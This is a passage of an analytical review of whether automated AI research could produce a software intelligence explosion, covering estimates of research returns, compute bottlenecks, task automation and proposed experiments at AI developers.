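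Other omissions suggest that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from later training and from better tools for using a model. They also measure how much less compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much less it takes to run one. And if AI gets smarter, it may solve problems that no number of mediocre researchers could.

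The growth equation itself may not hold at the speeds in question. Economists have tested such models on fields that grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. According to a summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified. That seems right, and the estimates justify treating r above 1 as a serious possibility but not assuming it.

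### The condition while people still do some of the research

With people still doing part of the research, research input rises less than in proportion to software efficiency, and an r above 1 may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

strength = returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

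If the strength is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to enough additional research for another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. With research fully automated and R proportional to A, the last two numbers multiply to 1, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

One estimate puts r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double, at 1, because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each grown about threefold a year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where each tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points. The loop would then sustain itself if one extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8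 made its research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual speed-up, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show any speed-up from AI, but Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x speed-up with Mythos. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. They think 4x is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period.

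A loop with a strength of 0.56 is too weak to sustain itself, but it can still double the speed of a company's progress. Each gain leads to others, and together they total 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original, counting the original itself. If staff and compute kept growing as before, software would eventually improve at least 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback.

Every input to this calculation is uncertain. In an unpolished research update on the METR website (METR, 2026), two of the economists who did the calculation call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on research is the most uncertain link. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average. AI gave almost no help at the start of the period, so the last few points probably added more than 9% each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep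 rising.

Developers' research budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of capability on research. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AIs as researchers shows roughly how much a proportional increase in AI labour would add to research. The estimate is this share multiplied by the value of one more point of capability relative to more copies of the same AI, which older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. With the higher value, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AIs as researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and with the lower value even the entire budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

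OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this coding averaged 5% of research spending, total research input was growing 4.5x a year rather than 3x. If software still improved only 3x a year, r would be 0.73 rather than 1.

A self-sustaining loop may also last only a short time. AI is likely to be better at some kinds of improvement, especially those a program can check, than at others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, it can at most halve the total cost. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these short-lived loops growth spurts, and a value of r measured during one would be too high for the period after it.

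### Putting in a twofold speed-up

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was published after these calculations and is a better basis than staff reports. But it can't directly replace the 4x, because it measures overall progress, including gains from compute. If software previously improved 3x a year and compute growth stays at 5x a year, software must now improve about 3.5 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

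METR credits AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, software would contribute 0.71 OOMs a year without AI's additional help and contributes 1.65 with it, so AI makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to several versions of this estimate, keeping r at 1 and the gain at 16 points.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort | Per index point | Strength of the loop |
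|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports, as in the original calculation | 4x | 9% | 0.56 |
| All of the acceleration comes from AI | 3.5x | 8% | 0.51 |
| 80% comes from AI | 2.3x | 5% | 0.34 |
| 80% comes from AI and l is 0.5 | 5.3x | 11% | 0.68 |

The value of l matters because, when researchers duplicate each other's work, going 2.3 times as fast takes more than 2.3 times as much research. At l = 0.5, it takes about 5.3 times as much (2.3 squared). The loop's value stays below 1 in all four versions, so the measured speed-up supports the original conclusion that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole.

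It is weaker evidence of the loop's strength at the end of the period. If all the rise in research effort came in the last eight points, the strength over those points would be 0.68 with l at 1 and 1.36 with l at 0.5, double the figures in the table. On the other hand, METR's estimate includes models that came after Opus 4.8, and spreading the same rise over 24 points would lower the table's figure with l at 1 from 0.34 to 0.23. Distinguishing these cases would take at least two measurements of the speed-up, made in the same way at different levels of capability.

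Naam claims in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's figures on how rarely its models finish long research tasks unaided, and an Anthropic chart that shows no research tasks that AI completes fully autonomously.

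Naam is right that full autonomy would not guarantee a runaway, since r could still be below 1. But his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak looks too pessimistic next to METR's figure. His estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and with Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs, research effort would then have risen only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. If AI makes software improve 2.3 times as fast, the loop is about three times too weak, or only 1.5 times too weak with l at 0.5. Naam's range would require a substantially lower r, which is possible because the historical estimates are weak.

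In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the speed-up changes the timescale but not the direction. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate based on models from before most of the acceleration. If AI now makes software improve 2.3 times as fast, the first doubling takes two months, and the further tenfold increase takes about seven and a half months instead of 17. These shorter times assume full automation and an r that stays at 1.39. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

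The recent speed-up in software progress could also mislead people who use it to estimate r. Dividing the faster rate of improvement by the growth in staff alone would give a very high r, but AI did part of the recent research, so its labour belongs in the research input too. For example, multiplying Tadepalli's 1.07 by 2.3 would give about 2.5, but this would wrongly count AI's labour as evidence that ideas had become easier to find.

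### Two conditions instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli's model, published in October, drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

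He instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on that share per unit of compute. (An AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient.) If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on its own tasks, but research is still held up by the tasks only people can do. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour. Progress can keep accelerating indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

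Each therefore has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates into a growth rate of about 2.5x a year. The main one uses falling prices for open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for better hardware. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4x a year. The ratio of the two rates, in logarithms, is 1.07, only just above the threshold. (Distillation, which makes falling prices a poor guide to progress at the frontier, is less of a problem here, because a cheaper copy of a researcher is still an extra researcher.)

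For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. It doubled every 131 days after 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He also has to assume how much the tasks still left to people slow the rest of the research. With his central value, halving the share that only people can do raises the limit on total research about sixfold. These inputs give a ratio of 3.45.

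On these figures, the capability condition is comfortably met, and it would still hold if the time horizon on real research tasks doubled only every 15 months. The bigger uncertainty is whether METR's tasks resemble AI research closely enough for the figures to apply to it.

The efficiency condition has almost no margin. Estimating the growth rate from the prices of open models alone gives a ratio of 1.36, but uncertainty in the price estimate means the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2. One of the other three sources counts only improvements that do not depend on scale, which grew by just 9% a year. Using that source alone would give a ratio of 0.1.

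Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both grew fast enough in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

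The model leaves out experiment compute, which could hold back research even if AI supplied plenty of labour. It also never lets AI do all of the research, so it can't represent what follows full automation, and it excludes AI with better judgement than any person about what to try. The growth rates also come from different periods, mostly since late 2022 for staff and from April 2024 to November 2025 for prices. The ratio of 1.07 is so close to 1 that using matching dates could easily push it below 1.

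### Measurements that would pin r down

Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing figures they presumably already keep. For the numerator of r, researchers need to know how much compute recent models took to train, and how much less an equally good model takes now. For the denominator, they need yearly spending on research staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to count researchers and engineers separately. They also ask for a price index, because compute gets cheaper every year and salaries don't. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide this spending.

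Published accounts would still not separate the effect of researchers from that of growing compute, since the two have risen together for years. To separate them, companies would need to measure how much compute each software improvement saves at several scales, including a fixed one. Tadepalli calculates that, in his model, knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

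Experiments could measure l and b directly, and they are much easier to run with AI agents than with people. A company could give the same research problem to groups of 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents that start from the same code and have the same amount of experiment compute. If each doubling of the group makes early progress 1.6 times as fast, l is 0.68. The company could then let one group continue without adding agents. If its pace has fallen to 60% by the time efficiency has doubled, b is 0.74, and r is 0.68/0.74, or 0.92. Each group can start without knowing what the others found, so the company can repeat the test as often as its budget allows.

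Such experiments would probably understate r for the field as a whole, because a single problem runs out of easy gains faster than AI research does. People have often noticed that agents make quick progress on one piece of code and then stall. The experiments would therefore have to include problems broad enough for agents to change approach, and last for months instead of days.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be rough but would at least show whether managers think labour or compute is scarcer.

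OpenAI could learn from its own recent history, since a 100-fold rise in the share of compute used for AI coding is a much bigger shock than anything in the historical data. If software progress barely changed in the following months, then either extra AI labour adds little or other inputs limited progress. If progress rose sharply and kept rising after spending growth levelled off, that would be the best evidence so far that the loop can sustain itself.

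## Whether a shortage of experiment compute would hold back automated research

So far, research input has mostly meant the number of researchers. But researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and that takes chips. Automating the researchers adds no chips, so a growing AI workforce has to share the same capacity for experiments.

Each automated researcher could have very little compute for experiments. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it set aside half of them for experiments, 5,000 human researchers would have 170 chips each. If the other half ran automated researchers, Chan and colleagues' estimate implies there would be about 10 million of them, and each could run experiments for about two hours a day on a single chip.

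Davidson sets out the sceptics' case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. They argue that researchers can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. Once researchers can't improve the experiments any further, progress on a fixed stock of chips has to slow down, however many AIs are writing code. Davidson isn't convinced, and he disagrees with the sceptics largely about how well labour can substitute for compute.

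### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm minimizing its costs will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. A high σ means that substitution is easy.

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

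R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), γ is the weight on compute, and R is the research input to the growth equation.

If the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays at 1, the effect of raising labour from 1 to 100 depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and R is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and R is 10. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and R is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table adds two more values of σ and a much larger workforce.

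| σ | R with 100 times the labour | R with a million times the labour | Ceiling on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and R has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

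Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which the feedback loop produces an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion too.

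An explosion requires a high r even in the middle case, where σ is 1. In the appendix to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. If companies spend their money sensibly, compute's weight in this case equals that share and labour's weight is one third, so r must exceed 3. Equivalently, r can be multiplied by one third and compared with 1. Their estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also drop below 1.

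### What the spending of four AI firms suggests

Whitfill and Wu try to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper over this period, while researchers did not. If firms responded by using far more compute per person, labour and compute are probably good substitutes. They estimate σ as the slope of a line relating log compute per employee to the log ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for constant differences between firms.

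There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and much of the data is guesswork. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each firm was probably using, adjusted for their speed.

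Research compute is the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu estimate it by adding up the training compute of the models each firm released in a year and dividing by three. They chose this ratio because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a firm to use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

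The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. In this version, the compute input is the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments became more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. For example, if that price halves while frontier runs grow fivefold, an experiment at 1% of frontier scale costs two and a half times as much. In the data, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet firms spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier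 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, baseline | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences due to local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

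They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. A value of 0.89 would mean that compute does set a limit, although with equal weights that limit would be about 325 times the original research input, too high to matter early in an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of the problems, including that they don't know which version is right. The baseline has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes the estimate completely. Wages, compute use and researcher productivity may also have influenced one another, and the model treats all labour as equally good.

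The fixed ratio of one to three weakens the near-frontier version most. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, because training compute is an explanatory variable and a third of it is used to calculate the dependent variable. A close fit is then almost guaranteed, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices.

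The ratio may be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. By that estimate, experiments, synthetic data and other research used nine times as much compute as final training, whereas the ratio implies a third as much. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not undermine the findings, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

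### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's strongest reply to the sceptics, in the Forethought note, is that software improvements also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ, so compute is no longer a bottleneck.

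In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, better software doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, because it also improves the frontier models. The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful as the best models improve.

Evidence from past innovations gives Davidson some support. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in LLaMA 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. At these rates, the fraction of a frontier run's compute needed to develop an innovation would fall about a hundredfold in five years. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to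 slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A compute requirement that doubles every year would still become a problem during an intelligence explosion. If the requirement rises because the remaining ideas are harder to test, it should grow with research progress rather than with time. At ten times the present pace of progress, it would double every five weeks. A developer that started with a thousand times the compute it needed would then run short within a year, unless better software reduced the compute needed per experiment at a similar rate.

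Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, as the sceptics claim, software progress should have slowed, and it has not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. This argument has two weaknesses. The leading companies have increased their share of the world's chips, so their own capacity for such experiments may have fallen much less. Some of the measured progress also came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale, and larger training runs would have sustained that part even if researchers found fewer new ideas.

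Small experiments can miss such improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares two changes to the transformer. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, helped at every size. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text, showed little benefit in small models. A laboratory that tested only small models might well have discarded multi-query attention.

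Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve the methods for doing so. But they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say researchers need more data to settle the question.

Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They might choose more promising ideas, design tests that answer several questions at once, and stop failing runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Whitfill and Wu count every employee equally, so their data cannot show an effect like this.

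Choosing better ideas to test can only increase progress so far, though. If one idea in twenty works when tested, and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many improvements. Perfect judgement would yield twenty times the original number. Further gains would require experiments that use less compute, or ideas that bring larger improvements.

### Estimates at extreme ratios

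Other industries have much better data. The economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Citing this estimate, writers at Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights, the ceiling on R at that elasticity is about six.

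According to Davidson, economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. He doubts that the ceiling for AI research is below 10, and even 30 seems low to him, given what AI researchers say they could do with unlimited labour. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But sceptics dispute the ceiling itself, so his estimate is more an informed guess than independent evidence.

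His doubts about the extrapolation are better founded. Most economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could change the ratio in AI research by a factor of thousands. Over such a large change, a small error in σ matters a great deal. With 100 times the labour, R is 6 if σ is 0.83 and 10 if σ is 1. With a million times the labour, R is 24 if σ is 0.83 and 1,000 if σ is 1.

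The same objection applies to the estimates that favour an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute per employee rose greatly. Automated research would lower it just as sharply, towards ratios at which none of these firms has worked. The formula assumes σ is the same in both directions, but the firms' ability to use more chips per person does not show that they could manage with fewer.

Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms gradually invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson expects AI researchers to do this in days or weeks instead of years. That could well be true of their own workflows, but they might still need to test ideas at scale, however they reorganise their work.

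In spring 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, despite the bottleneck in experiment compute. METR later found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but that doesn't test Davidson's estimate because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing.

### Trials with randomised compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and seeing how much each discovers. Such a trial would have to include very large cuts. The table shows the research input R that the production function predicts, again with equal weights, for a team whose compute budget is cut while its labour stays the same.

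| Compute budget | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A half | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| A hundredth | 2% | 10% | 30% |

Halving compute budgets would not distinguish the three cases in any realistic trial. Cutting them a hundredfold would separate the cases clearly, and would create the same ratio of labour to compute as hiring a hundred times as many researchers. Estimates for modest cuts are therefore little help in predicting an explosion. A commenter on the forum version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and 3.5 times slower with fully automated ones, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. Even if the guess for human researchers is right, it is compatible with a wide range of elasticities.

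Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise the labour and compute that teams receive. They concede that this is expensive with people and suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments among the data they hoped for.

The tools for a trial with agents already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which an AI agent does research on a fixed budget. Generating data, training models and evaluating them all use up the budget, and when it runs out, even a training run in progress stops. The agent can check how much is left at any time, so deciding how to use the budget is part of the task. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same.

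Without randomisation, it would be hard to tell whether more compute caused better results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports on 312 runs by AI coding agents. Among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't show that the extra compute caused the better scores, because an agent whose search is going well may carry on for longer. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still carried out the full 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute, so low compute use wasn't a sign of giving up.

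A good trial for measuring σ would extend the one for measuring r, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents work on the same problem. It would randomly assign each group the full budget of experiment compute, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it. It would also limit how much the agents think, because thinking is the labour in this experiment and groups short of chips would otherwise do more of it. A short trial would underestimate σ, because agents with few chips need time to reorganise their work.

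Experimenters could adapt *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, to measure how much compute good judgement can save. In the test, one AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. The budget is 40 hours on a single H100, about 20 days' share of compute for one of the 10 million AI researchers in the earlier example. Repeating the test with 4 hours and 400 hours would show whether a better researcher with less compute can match a worse one with more.

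Finally, the experimenters would have to retrain models with the winning ideas at perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 times the original scale. If the gains found on small budgets hold up, small experiments are a good guide and Whitfill and Wu's baseline is closer to the truth, whereas the near-frontier version is closer if the gains shrink or vanish. The larger runs should also include a random sample of the ideas that the agents rejected, because otherwise the experimenters would miss any idea that, like multi-query attention, shows its value only at larger scale.

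These checks would be the expensive part of the trial. A run at 1% of the compute used for Grok 4 would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Very few organisations could afford such a run, and nearly all of them are the companies whose progress the trial is meant to predict.

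## How long the last research tasks resist automation

Automated research could run short of human labor as well as chips. As long as people have to do some of the work themselves, their time may limit how fast the research goes.

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work instantly and at no cost. The researcher must still do the other ten hours, so they can complete at most ten times as many projects as before. Making the AI better at its share of the work would not raise that limit. If AI can do 99 of the hours, the limit rises to 100 times as many projects.

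Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic is a textbook example because Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

Economists describe such tasks as complements, or weak links. The constant-elasticity formula works for tasks as well as for labour and compute. If AI does a share x of equally important tasks in unlimited amounts, and people move to the remaining ones, research speeds up by at most

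(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x | 1,000,000x |

In the 100-hour project, σ is 0 because every project needs its ten human hours, whatever AI does with the rest. Davidson's guess in the Full Takeoff Model corresponds to a σ of 2/3. With a higher σ, a researcher whose AI assistants can test a hundred ideas doesn't need to be so good at guessing which one will work, though the tests still need chips.

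The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. With σ at 0, it is 10x when people do 10% of the work, 20x at 5% and 40x at 2.5%, so each halving of the human share doubles research input. In the growth equation, input that doubles at regular intervals eventually produces only a steady pace of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, the halvings have to come more and more quickly, which could happen if each better AI takes over the remaining tasks faster than the last. If the human share stays at 1%, research input stops growing and progress gradually slows. A task that takes two years to automate would therefore mostly delay an explosion, but one that takes twenty could prevent it.

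Chan and colleagues cite, as indirect evidence, a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research.

### Choosing directions and judging results

The tasks that people expect to resist automation longest lack quick, clear feedback. The best known is research taste, the ability to pick problems and approaches that prove worth the effort. Another is judging unclear results, since an experiment may find nothing because the idea is wrong or because the test was too weak. Long projects are also hard because they may go weeks without a score that shows whether the work is making progress.

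AI quickly learns to code because a program can check code within minutes, and reinforcement learning can use the result. But it may take months to learn that a research direction was poor, and nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still regard choosing directions as their own strength. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's flagship models. Staff in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining staff had worked out solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure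 this would last. These are self-assessments, which proved unreliable in METR's trial.

Usage records are consistent with what the staff say. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted the text from its coding agents by research phase, and only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. But a decision takes few words, so a small share of the text could still contain a large share of the judgement.

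Direct tests of taste are more favourable to AI. Anthropic compared the next steps people chose in research sessions with those its models chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to work on for a year, and 64% is a modest lead over 50%. Still, these results make it hard to argue that AI cannot learn taste.

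### The developers' measures of automation

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe such work as completed by AI with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's chart, which Naam cited for its lack of fully autonomous work, also shows Claude collaborating on or leading over 90% of the total.

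Anthropic's own models made these ratings. A generous rater would inflate the level, and if the rating model changed between February and August, that could inflate the trend too. Even if 26% is accurate, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast with σ at 0 if AI did that share of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest. Most of any larger speed-up has to come from the work that people still lead with AI's help.

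OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for a lot of human help, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the tasks where judgement matters most.

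In its November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

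In these figures, agents did better at analysis than at some kinds of coding, which doesn't fit the idea that engineering will be automated first and judgement last. But researchers decide what to delegate, and they may hand over only the analysis that looks routine. They may also delegate different tasks as models improve, as OpenAI itself warns, so the trend in success rates reflects both the models and the choice of tasks.

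A survey question gives a rough idea of how much human work agents replace. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By the logic of the 100-hour project, agents are then worth about as much as a machine that takes over 40 of the hours. Yet according to the Russian article's figures, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days for every researcher's day in October. We would expect so much extra labour to bring such a limited gain if human tasks or chips were holding back the research.

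OpenAI also rates its models' capability for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to model capabilities. None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reached the High threshold. As quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

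The tests behind the rating have clear answers or scores. Models have to find the cause of failed experiments, write faster code for OpenAI's chips, train a small language model in less time, improve an existing model through further training, and compete on machine learning problems. A High rating is therefore good evidence of skill at research engineering but provides little evidence about research taste.

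### Giving agents whole projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence on open-ended research, from an experiment with complete projects. Agents were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it is used to. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

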